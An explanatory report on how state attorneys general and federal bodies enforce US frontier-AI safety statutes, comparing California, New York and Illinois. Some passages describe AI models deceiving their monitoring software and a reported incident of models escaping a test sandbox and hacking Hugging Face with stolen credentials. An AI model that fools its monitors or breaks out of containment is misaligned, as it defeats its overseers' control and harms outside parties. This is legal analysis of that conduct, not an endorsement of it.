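# State and federal enforcement of AI safety law in the United States: discretion, capacity and compliance

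## Who enforces AI safety law in the United States

AI safety law in the United States consists mainly of state statutes. They require the companies that build the most capable AI models to publish how they guard against catastrophe, report serious incidents to a public authority, and follow their published safety plans. California enacted the first in September 2025, followed by New York that December and Illinois in July 2026. The state attorney general is primarily responsible for enforcement. This official is the state's chief legal officer, is elected in most states, and brings civil cases on the state's behalf. The attorney general's office also pursues consumer fraud, oversees charities and defends the state in court, so AI cases compete with this other work for lawyers and money.

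The effect of these statutes therefore depends a good deal on how one busy office enforces them. An ordinary breach, such as a developer reporting a safety incident late, illustrates this.

### A late report in California

Suppose that on March 1, 2026, engineers at a large AI company find that one of its models has been feeding false records to the software that monitors it. The model was doing routine internal work at the time, and nobody was testing it for deception. The engineers conclude that the behavior materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The company tells the state on April 10, forty days later.

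The California statute is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year, including its affiliates' revenue. The statute defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without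 meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work) that results in death or bodily injury. The second is a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and the third is harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The imagined incident is of this fourth kind. The developer had 15 days from discovery, until March 16, to report it and was more than three weeks late. If the incident had posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury,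 the limit would have been 24 hours.

The report goes to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, through a portal on the page of its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The report needs only the event's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description and a note on whether it involved internal use of the model. The office must review the report, but SB 53 gives it no power to fine the company, sue it or compel it to produce documents. It may pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", after weighing trade secrets and security, but no provision requires it to alert the state attorney general to a missed deadline.

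Only the state attorney general can take the matter to court. SB 53 adds no investigative powers, so the office would rely on its general subpoena power under California's Government Code. It might learn of the delay from the emergency office, the press, or an employee, since SB 53 protects staff who handle these risks when they disclose violations to the attorney general. If the office sues and wins, the company pays a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, scaled to severity. The statute does not define what counts as a single violation, but one late report would presumably count once.

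Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. If the attorney general declines, the emergency office, local prosecutors and members of the public cannot collect the penalty instead. An employee can sue over retaliation, as the law firm Steptoe points out, but not over a late incident report. Most people who might object would never hear of the late report, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the annual summary that the emergency office must produce from January 1, 2027 contains only anonymized, aggregated information.

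Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to large ones. A developer with $400 million in revenue that filed on the same late date would have broken the law but would face no civil penalty under it.

### Discretion and capacity

Enforcement discretion or a lack of enforcement capacity could explain why the office does nothing about the late report. Enforcement discretion is an enforcer's freedom to decide whether to investigate, whom to charge, what to seek and when to settle. Lawyers call it prosecutorial discretion when the enforcer is a prosecutor or an attorney general. Enforcement capacity is the staff, money, technical expertise, legal powers and access to information that an enforcer can use.

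Two offices could let the same forty-day report pass for different reasons. In the first, a lawyer who knows the statute and an engineer who can read the company's logs decide that the delay came from honest confusion and harmed nobody. Staff in the second think the delay is serious and suspect that the company knew of the incident well before March 1. But the office employs no one who could establish this from the logs, and the lawyer in charge has an opioid trial in two weeks. It also lets the report pass, and the public record is empty in both cases.

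More money would help an office that lacks the staff to enforce the law, but it might change nothing in an office that has the staff and chooses not to act. A legal duty to investigate every late report would bind the office that chooses not to act, but the understaffed office could not meet it. Much of the argument over who should enforce AI safety law depends on which of these offices a person has in mind. In practice the two causes also overlap, because an office short of engineers will tend to choose cases that do not need any.

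In February 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta described an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program" that was "beefing up" in-house expertise, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

### Where an enforcer gets to choose

Bonta's dealings with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, show discretion at work through most of the life of a case.

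The California attorney general's discretion begins with the decision whether to open an investigation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied it. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of a company, which must adopt a safety plan of its own choosing and be honest about it. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office told Fortune (2026) that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", but did not commit to any action in this case. SB 53 sets no deadline for the office to answer a complaint and no procedure for rejecting one.

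A much larger incident came in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models were running in an isolated test environment with the usual safety filters switched off. They found a way onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, partly by using stolen credentials. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack because the duty covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and because the statute excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

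But deception of the developer is reportable even without injury, and the exclusion covers only an evaluation designed to elicit that deception. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking. It would take evidence from inside the company to determine whether the models deceived OpenAI's own controls or merely broke through them, and whether the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. An enforcer keen to bring a reporting case could argue that the law applied, but the uncertainty would also be a respectable reason not to pursue one.

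Bonta opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and by the end of the month had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, an order to hand over information. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes a general inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks at the company, including the Hugging Face attack. An enforcer can choose how broad to make such a demand. A broad one can turn up violations that nobody has alleged, but it also commits staff to reading whatever the company hands over.

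The office then has to decide whether to sue, whom, under what law and for what. Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The suit relies on public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law, not SB 53, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Public nuisance is an old doctrine against conduct that endangers the community at large. The Unfair Competition Law is a general consumer protection statute against unfair or deceptive business practices, and a state attorney general can apply it to an AI company without any AI-specific legislation.

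The remedies may help explain why Bonta sued under general laws rather than SB 53. The enforcement clause of SB 53 provides only for a capped penalty. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he calls risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Under the general laws, he also avoids arguing over what counts as a critical safety incident. He still has to prove his allegations, which OpenAI disputes.

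OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected in a statement to CBS News that the state seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the leading developers have recognized. This complaint about the state's discretion has some basis, since KQED noted in July that Anthropic, a rival developer, had also disclosed containment failures. An enforcer can answer that the worst incident deserves the first suit, but the companies that disclose the most can also be the easiest to sue.

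Most civil cases end in a settlement, and the enforcing office decides how much money or changed conduct to accept. It must then decide how closely to monitor compliance. A company's promise to isolate test environments properly does little good if nobody inspects them, and if the promise runs for five years, the office needs engineers to check it for that long.

One office's choices do not bind the others. The Associated Press reported that at least eight states had sued OpenAI before Bonta did, over harm they say ChatGPT does to children and vulnerable adults. Pennsylvania joined a 15-state coalition that demanded answers about the Hugging Face breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026). These states act under their own general laws, and none of them can collect a penalty under SB 53 if California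 chooses not to.

### Courts and the decision not to enforce

A person who thinks a federal enforcer has wrongly let a company off can almost never get a judge to order the enforcer to act, because of two Supreme Court decisions.

In Heckler v. Chaney (1985), the Supreme Court held that an agency's refusal to enforce the law is presumptively unreviewable in court. Prisoners sentenced to death had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs for lethal injection, a purpose for which the agency had never approved them. When the agency refused, the prisoners sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, the federal statute that lets people challenge agency decisions in court. The Court thought an agency was better placed than a judge to weigh whether a violation has occurred, whether the agency is likely to win, whether the case fits its policies and whether its resources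 are better spent elsewhere. It added that an agency that declines to act does not exercise coercive power over anyone's liberty or property, so there is less for a court to protect.

That list includes resources as a reason for deference. An enforcer may therefore lawfully decline to act because it lacks capacity, and a court will not usually ask whether the shortage was real.

Congress can overcome the presumption by writing guidelines that tell an agency when it must enforce, and a court can then hold the agency to them. The Court also left open whether the presumption applies when an agency adopts a general policy so extreme that it amounts to abdicating its statutory duties. A federal AI statute could include enforcement guidelines, for instance by providing that the agency "shall investigate" every late incident report and publish its reasons for closing a file.

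A plaintiff must also have standing, the legal stake needed to bring a case in federal court. In United States v. Texas (2023), Texas and Louisiana challenged federal guidelines that set priorities for immigration arrests. They argued that the governing statutes required more arrests than the guidelines would produce, and that the states bore the cost. The Court held that the two states lacked standing, relying on an older principle that one party has no judicially enforceable interest in the prosecution of another. The majority left open the possibility of standing in some other cases, including those involving selective prosecution, a complete abandonment of enforcement, or specific authorization from Congress to sue. If a federal office took over enforcement of AI safety law and then enforced little, a state that disagreed would probably have no way to make it do more unless Congress had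 provided one.

Neither decision governs a state attorney general, because Heckler interprets a statute about federal agencies and Texas applies a limit that the US Constitution places on federal courts. State courts apply their own law and generally reach a similar result. Someone who wants to compel a state official to act usually seeks a writ of mandate (mandamus in many states), a court order to perform a clear legal duty. Courts do not ordinarily use the writ to control decisions that call for the official's judgment, such as whether to sue. The California Supreme Court said in Dix v. Superior Court (1991), a criminal case, that the prosecutor alone ordinarily chooses whom to charge. California's constitution requires the state attorney general to see that the laws are "uniformly and adequately enforced", but those words are too general to require any particular lawsuit.

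SB 53 probably leaves the state attorney general free to decide whether to seek a penalty. It provides that a company that breaks certain of its rules "shall be subject to" a penalty, which someone may argue makes enforcement mandatory, but the clause sets what the company may owe and who may ask for it. In Castle Rock v. Gonzales (2005), the US Supreme Court declined to read even a Colorado statute that told police they "shall arrest" as ending a long tradition of police discretion. The remaining checks on a state attorney general are mostly political: voters, the legislature that sets the budget, and the press.

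### The three state statutes

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would follow. The amending act of March 2026 repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one, so law-firm notes from before the change describe rules that no longer exist. The comparison below uses the amended text in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the text of SB 53. For Illinois Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), it uses the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the start dates also draw on a summary in the National Law Review (2026).

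| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; framework duties and penalties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; exempts academic research at accredited colleges in the state | Same thresholds |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred; same 24-hour rule | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule |
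| Recipient of reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and state attorney general |
| Enforcer | State attorney general only | State attorney general; the new office for registration failures | State attorney general only; the emergency agency for registration failures |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for registration failures | Same as New York |
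| Audits | None required | None required | Independent audit every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower rules | Ban on retaliation and gag clauses; anonymous internal channel at large developers | None in the act | Ban on retaliation and gag clauses; anonymous internal channel at large developers |
| Private right of action | Only for employees, over retaliation | None | None |
| Effective dates | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |

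A private right of action, in the second-to-last row, lets injured people sue under the statute without waiting for a public enforcer. New York and Illinois expressly rule it out, while SB 53 says only that the state attorney general alone can seek the penalty and that the law's duties do not limit remedies under other law. A plaintiff might therefore be able to cite a breach of SB 53 in a suit on another ground, though it is uncertain whether a court would accept that.

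The three statutes share most of their wording, and all contain an unusual requirement that a large developer write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, the document that sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Failing to follow the framework is a violation, so the company writes much of the rule that the state attorney general will later apply. A vague framework is hard to breach, and a more precise one is easier to enforce only for someone who can find out what happened inside the company. A misleading statement about compliance escapes penalty if the company made it in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it.

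The most useful difference for enforcement is who is told about an incident. In Illinois, the state attorney general and the emergency agency would receive the forty-day report on the same day, and both would have a duty to review it. The New York office "shall consider" sending reports to the state attorney general, but it doesn't have to send them. California's emergency office is only permitted to forward them. The deadlines also differ. In New York and Illinois, they can start from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company gains less by delaying its formal conclusion that something went wrong.

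Illinois also requires every large developer, starting in 2028, to hire an independent auditor with expertise in frontier model safety. The developer cannot have a financial interest in the auditor, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to the unredacted documents and must describe any material departure from the requirements. Within 30 days the developer must publish a redacted report and send it to the emergency agency and the state attorney general. The developer makes the redactions, which could limit what the attorney general sees, though it must keep an unredacted copy. Even so, the attorney general would begin with a specialist's account of what went wrong, which neither of the other statutes provides.

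California's statute gives whistleblowers the strongest protection of the three. If an employee shows that protected activity contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. A court can also order interim relief and award legal fees. Illinois copied the ban on retaliation but not these provisions, and it did not include retaliation among the violations that carry a penalty, so an employee there has to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. California's new provisions cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a problem has to rely on older law.

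New York and Illinois charge large developers a share of the cost of administering each state's statute. The money goes to the agency that receives developers' filings, which is the Department of Financial Services in New York and the emergency agency in Illinois. The New York department's new office may also write regulations and add reporting requirements. Neither charge directly pays for the lawyers who would bring a penalty case, although Illinois sends the penalties it collects to a fund of the state attorney general. SB 53 has no such charge.

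The AI safety statutes all provide limited remedies. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a chart by Gluck on the Future of Privacy Forum's website, lists injunctions among New York's remedies, but the enforcement section of the amended act provides only for a civil penalty. New York's attorney general can seek an injunction against repeated illegality under a general statute, Executive Law section 63(12), much as Bonta used general law in California. The penalties are small compared with the revenue of any company large enough to owe them.

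### The federal gap and three answers to it

In early December 2026 no federal statute on frontier AI was in force, and of the three state statutes only California's had taken effect. The companies' main federal commitment was a voluntary accord promising "robust internal controls". The heads or senior executives of six large technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it at the White House in late September, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. President Trump had signed an executive order the year before aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, but an executive order cannot by itself override a state statute. That requires a valid federal law or a regulation authorized by statute.

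Federal law can displace state law, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can set a federal ceiling, which bars stricter state rules, or a federal floor, which allows them. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. All three state statutes also let a developer meet state duties by complying with a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent. In California and New York, this option covers incident reporting. In Illinois, it covers the whole act, but only if the federal standard also requires independent audits. So far, there are few federal standards that a state could designate.

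State officials mostly blame Congress for the gap. Governor JB Pritzker, who signed the Illinois statute, complained that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation", the Daily Herald reported. Bonta and a bipartisan group of his counterparts wrote to Congress in September asking for immediate action on large AI models. Bonta has also opposed federal attempts to stop states from regulating, and warned against giving Congress exclusive authority when it has been deadlocked on data protection and AI for years, according to The Star. These positions are consistent if federal rules set a minimum that states can exceed.

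There are three positions on who should enforce AI safety law. The first would leave enforcement to state attorneys general, who already have the statutes, subpoena power and at least one large case. The second favors a federal agency with its own staff and budget, and bills such as the FRONTIER Act would put part of this in place. The third is concurrent enforcement, in which federal and state authorities can both enforce the same law, so one may still pursue a company that the other declines to pursue.

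## The case for state attorneys general

State attorneys general have made much of the case for their own role in letters to Congress. In November 2025, 36 of them signed a letter opposing a ban on state AI laws, which lawmakers were reportedly planning to attach to a military funding bill. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), which sent the letter, lists signers from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Democrats from North Carolina and New York led the effort with Republicans from Utah and New Hampshire. North Carolina's Jeff Jackson said Congress had produced no real safeguards of its own and should not now "block the states from stepping up", according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Opposing Potential Ban* (2025).

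### What the attorneys general argue

The attorneys general mainly argue that they can act now because general state law already covers AI companies. States must be "empowered to apply existing laws and formulate new approaches", they wrote, as quoted in The Spokesman-Review. California's Rob Bonta sent Congress his own letter that month (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). He pointed out that AI companies must obey the state's consumer protection, privacy and civil rights laws like anyone else doing business there.

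Some offices had already used these laws. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general obtained $2.5 million from a student loan company over lending practices that included its use of AI models, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *State Enforcement in the Wake of Trump Executive Order*. The case rested on consumer protection and fair lending law, and Massachusetts had no AI statute.

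That case concerned borrowers who had already dealt with the company. Consumer protection law is harder to apply to a dangerous model that has not left the laboratory, because the attorney general must usually identify a deceptive statement or an unfair practice. The new AI safety statutes help indirectly. A developer that has to publish a safety framework makes public promises that a state can compare with what the company does.

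Attorneys general also answer to voters. Forty-three states elect theirs (Dishman, 2019, *Enforcement Piggybacking and Multistate Actions*), whereas the president appoints the heads of most federal agencies. A Californian who thinks the attorney general is too lenient with AI companies can vote for someone else. But a catastrophe caused by a model built in San Francisco could kill people in Ohio, who can't vote for the official who enforces California's SB 53.

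The third part of the argument concerns capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. According to Dishman, a federal agency can be captured because its staff deal with the same few companies for years and may hope to work for them later, while the companies lobby the congressional committees that control the agency's budget. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 1993 to 2001, recalled that Congress constantly threatened to cut the commission's budget if he regulated aggressively.

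An agency's own leaders can also stop its work. In late 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced that it would stop requesting the Federal Reserve money that funds it. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026), a federal court in Oregon has since held that the bureau's director must request the money, a ruling that 22 state attorneys general publicized as a victory.

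A company that wants to stop state enforcement has to persuade many separate attorneys general from both parties. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, 15 Republican attorneys general wrote to the company in August, and a mostly Democratic group of 26 wrote to Congress in September. Only Oklahoma's attorney general signed both letters (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026, *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI*). Attorneys general from 38 states signed at least one.

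This protection is much weaker under the AI safety statutes than under general law. Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53's penalty clause, so a developer that persuaded that office not to sue would face no penalties under the clause, even if other states' attorneys general objected.

The September letter also complicates the case for relying on the states. Its signers wrote that they were "working to hold frontier AI labs accountable under existing state laws" but that federal oversight was urgently needed to prevent disasters, according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026). They asked for expert federal oversight of safety testing and government-led investigations of incidents, with public findings. They also wanted Congress to leave state laws in place and let state officials enforce the federal rules, according to the Illinois Attorney General's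 Office's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026).

Eleven states that signed the November 2025 letter did not sign this one, and all eleven had Republican attorneys general when they signed the first. More attorneys general evidently supported protecting state power from Congress than asking Congress to regulate. Oklahoma's Gentner Drummond was the only Republican state attorney general in the September group.

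### How a multistate action works

A single office can struggle to take on a very large company, so attorneys general often investigate together. They call this a multistate action, or a multistate. Any two or more states can start one, and no state has to join.

A few states usually volunteer to lead a multistate investigation and form an executive committee. The participating offices and the company negotiate confidentiality agreements that let the states share what they learn. The committee then coordinates demands for documents. Each attorney general can investigate only under their own state's law, often by issuing a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena and can precede any lawsuit. Coordination reduces duplicate work for the states and saves the company from answering dozens of slightly different requests.

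Lawyers from several offices then share the reading and the interviews. A state with no engineer of its own can benefit from an expert another state has hired, which could matter a good deal in an AI case. If the evidence is strong enough, the executive committee negotiates with the company over money and changes in conduct, and proposes how the states should divide the money. At a 2024 conference, attorneys general complained that some committees had chosen divisions unfair to other members, according to Crowell & Moring's *State Attorney General Perspectives on Improving the Multistate Investigation Process*.

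States in a multistate settlement share terms, but each typically files its own version in its own courts, so a deal with 40 attorneys general produces 40 agreements, as the National Association of Attorneys General explains. A state that dislikes the terms can leave and pursue the company alone.

Between 2018 and 2020, groups of attorneys general settled with very large companies, including Uber, Wells Fargo and the credit bureau Equifax, according to NAAG. But some cases yield little and take years. In September 2026, 43 attorneys general settled with the medical testing company Labcorp over a data breach at one of its debt collectors in 2019, when OpenAI's most advanced language model was GPT-2. The settlement was for about $2.3 million, or a little over $50,000 per attorney general on average, according to Crowell & Moring. Labcorp also agreed to strengthen its security program and bring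 in an outside assessor.

At a 2022 panel described in Kelley Drye's *State AGs Highlight Changes to NAAG and Multistate Enforcement for 2023*, attorneys general and senior staff from Illinois and Tennessee said multistate cases are slow partly because state laws differ, documents accumulate, and the states disagree with each other as well as with the company. One state acting alone can move faster. Bonta sued OpenAI about four months after the Hugging Face attack, although he has not yet proved anything in court. A multistate case is therefore better suited to winning a large settlement over past conduct than to stopping a model that a company plans to release next month.

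### Power over charities and the OpenAI restructuring

State attorneys general also supervise charities, and they can go to court if a charity's managers divert its assets from the purpose for which donors gave them. This power has given two attorneys general direct influence over safety at one frontier developer.

OpenAI is based in California and began in 2015 as a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware. It later created a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control. In December 2024 the company proposed a restructuring that would have ended that control. In May 2025, after discussions with Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, it announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge.

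Both attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead in October 2025. Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Under the terms, however, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security questions, not shareholders' financial interests.

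OpenAI's nonprofit appoints and can remove the corporation's directors. It also keeps the Safety and Security Committee, which can order the company to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board and may attend the corporation's board meetings, but cannot be a director of the corporation. OpenAI must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

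No state AI statute gives an attorney general this much say over how a company makes its safety decisions. SB 53 lets a developer write its own safety framework and penalizes the developer for not following it. Jennings and Bonta negotiated who decides whether a model is safe enough to release and what those people may consider. They had this leverage because OpenAI needed to avoid a court fight over the restructuring. They would not have it with Google or Meta, which have never been charities.

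It is harder to tell whether the terms have made OpenAI safer. Less than nine months after they took effect, the company's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The board's safety committee has authority over how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, so it can demand better isolation, but it first has to learn that the isolation is poor. OpenAI said in August that the committee was overseeing its review of the attack, according to Connecticut Daily Intel. The attorneys general can ask what that review found, but they do not sit on the committee.

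### Elections, penalties and donations

The elections that make attorneys general accountable also give them reasons to choose cases for publicity. Many later run for governor, and suing a famous AI company attracts more attention than carefully checking incident reports. Commentary on Mondaq, written for companies that use AI, warns that voters' interest in AI pressures attorneys general to act before clear legal standards exist.

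Money can distort their choices too. In *For-Profit Public Enforcement* (2014), the law professors Margaret Lemos and Max Minzner challenged the assumption that public enforcers, unlike private lawyers, have no financial stake in winning. They argued that an office allowed to keep part of what it recovers has a reason to seek large sums even when another remedy would benefit the public more. An office that hands everything to the state treasury may still seek large sums, because a dollar total is an easy way to advertise success.

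Illinois has the kind of arrangement that worried them, since its attorney general's fund receives the penalties under its AI safety statute. But the statute caps those penalties so low that they offer little reward for a difficult case against a frontier developer. The financial incentive is greater under general consumer protection law, where a multistate case can recover hundreds of millions of dollars. A 2019 report by Philip Mattera and Anthony Baggaley, summarized in Open Casebook's *Multistate Advocacy*, counted $106 billion in penalties from multistate cases. Banks and other financial companies paid $70 billion of that in 122 settlements.

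Business critics see a pattern in such figures. The American Tort Reform Association (ATRA, 2022), which lobbies to limit civil lawsuits, accused NAAG of promoting "entrepreneurial litigation" against one industry after another. The attorneys general on the 2022 panel replied that NAAG only handles administration and has no say in whom the states investigate.

Dishman worries that states have reason to join a multistate case already under way, because they can share in the money while the lead states do most of the work. One large company may then pay more than its conduct warrants while nobody pursues lesser-known offenders. In AI, this could mean many suits against OpenAI after a public scandal and little interest in a rival whose failures never reached the press.

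Campaign money tends to push the other way, toward leniency. In 2014 the New York Times reporter Eric Lipton documented how corporate lawyers and lobbyists used donations and sponsored conferences to gain access to attorneys general of both parties, then urged them to drop investigations or accept gentler settlements. In some of the cases he reported, the office backed off afterward. This is good evidence that companies buy access, but weaker evidence that a donation changed a particular decision, since the office might have dropped a poor case anyway.

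Defenders of the states can fairly answer that federal enforcers have incentives too. Lemos and Minzner included federal agencies in their criticism, and Dishman describes federal lawyers who avoid hard cases while they build a record that will impress a private employer. A donor who wants to end a multistate case would also need to win over many offices, since the remaining states can continue when one leaves. This last point does not apply to SB 53, because a donor would need to influence only one office.

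### Conflicting readings of the law

The United States has more than fifty attorneys general, each free to set priorities, so a company may face several interpretations of the same words. The law firm Kelley Drye warned in 2022 that states acting separately could produce competing definitions of "dark patterns" and leave companies unsure how to comply. The term refers to website designs that manipulate people, such as a cancel button that is nearly impossible to find.

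Three years later, attorneys general from about 40 states told leading AI companies that chatbots which flatter users or feed their delusions could count as dark patterns under existing state law, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025). A court might accept that reading, but a chatbot developer would have had trouble predicting it from older cases about cancel buttons.

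That letter also shows how attorneys general limit the problem, because it gave the companies one interpretation from some 40 states at once. A multistate settlement does the same for remedies, since its conduct terms can apply in every participating state. Coordination is voluntary, though. When 35 attorneys general sent a joint letter to the AI company xAI in early 2026 about sexualized images made with its chatbot Grok, California did not sign and ran a formal investigation instead, according to Mondaq's *35 State AGs Don't Grok XAI, Issue Letter Of Concern*.

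The shared wording of the three frontier AI statutes leaves less room for conflict than consumer law does. But three attorneys general will apply that wording and three sets of state courts will interpret it, and the US Supreme Court does not settle what a state statute means. If New York's courts decided that an escape from a test environment was a reportable incident and California's disagreed, both rulings would stand until a legislature changed the text.

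A developer that offers the same model nationwide would probably follow the stricter reading everywhere. Reporting an extra incident is a small burden. A demand to change how it trains a model would be a much larger one, and would let one state's elected official set policy for the whole country. The September letter's signers partly accepted this criticism when they asked Congress for "uniform and transparent government-led incident response".

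### Whether Washington can stop state enforcement

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 to curb state AI laws. He directed the US Attorney General to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge these laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state AI laws and make states with those laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. He also directed two agencies to look for ways to override state rules: the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency.

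State attorneys general resisted early. In a December 18 letter, 23 of them, including the Republicans from Tennessee and Utah, told the FCC that it had no authority over state AI laws. They argued that it could not claim that power "unless it was prepared to regulate the entire economy", according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026). Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, who led the letter, also threatened to sue over the order.

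The test case was Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which required companies to take reasonable care that AI systems used in important decisions, such as hiring and lending, did not discriminate unlawfully. Only the state attorney general could enforce it. Trump had singled out the act in his order, arguing that it might force AI models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on different groups.

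xAI sued in April 2026 to block the act before it took effect, and the Justice Department intervened on the company's side. The parties then agreed to a pause, and Colorado replaced the act on May 14.

The pause that both sides accepted did not decide whether the law was valid, and Colorado replaced the law through its own political process. Some accounts nonetheless describe this as a victory in court for xAI and the administration. The lawsuit was also not the only pressure on the state. Governor Jared Polis had voiced reservations when he signed the original act, and legislators had already postponed its start once.

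The administration still got much of what it wanted, since the law it had attacked never took effect in its original form. A state that faces both a wealthy company and the Justice Department may rewrite its statute rather than risk years of litigation. Despite the pressure, Weiser kept his powers under Colorado's general consumer protection law, and in September he signed the letter asking Congress to regulate frontier AI.

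The FTC's part of the order rests on the more unusual theory that the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make developers alter a model's truthful answers, because those laws force developers to deceive users. The FTC proposed a policy statement on preemption in July 2026. Even a final statement would only give the agency's view of the law, which a judge could reject. The theory also fits the frontier AI statutes poorly, because they require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, not to change what a model tells its users.

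Congress, unlike the president, could displace state AI laws outright. It considered doing so twice in 2025, first through a ten-year moratorium and then through the military funding bill, and dropped the idea both times after opposition from both parties. Attorneys general helped defeat these plans, but they have no legal defense against a valid statute that takes away their authority. Even their consumer protection suits would survive only if Congress worded the statute narrowly enough.

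The attorneys general disagree about what they would accept in return for giving up some of that authority. Bonta wants any federal AI law to be "a floor, not a ceiling". Colorado's Weiser was more flexible. He wrote in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE: AI Moratorium Comment* that Congress could appropriately preempt state regulation if the federal rules were strong enough and state attorneys general could enforce them.

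## The case for a federal agency with its own staff and budget

Some state attorneys general already accept much of the case for a federal agency. In September 2026, 26 of them wrote to Congress that they wanted to keep their own powers, but they also asked for expert federal oversight of safety testing. That is work for a dedicated agency, one whose main task is to administer and enforce one field of law with its own staff and budget. Supporters of such an agency argue that lawsuits come too late for the risks these laws address, because a lawsuit can punish a company and change what it does next but cannot undo a catastrophe.

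### What a state office would struggle to do

About one American in nine lives in California. If the state's attorney general spends money to prevent a nationwide disaster, California taxpayers pay the full cost, while people elsewhere get most of the benefit. Enforcement could also drive away a large employer. The state therefore has reason to enforce too little, whereas a federal agency answers to everyone at risk nationwide. California has not behaved this way so far, since it passed the first frontier AI statute and then sued OpenAI. But its next attorney general could reasonably decide to put local fraud victims first.

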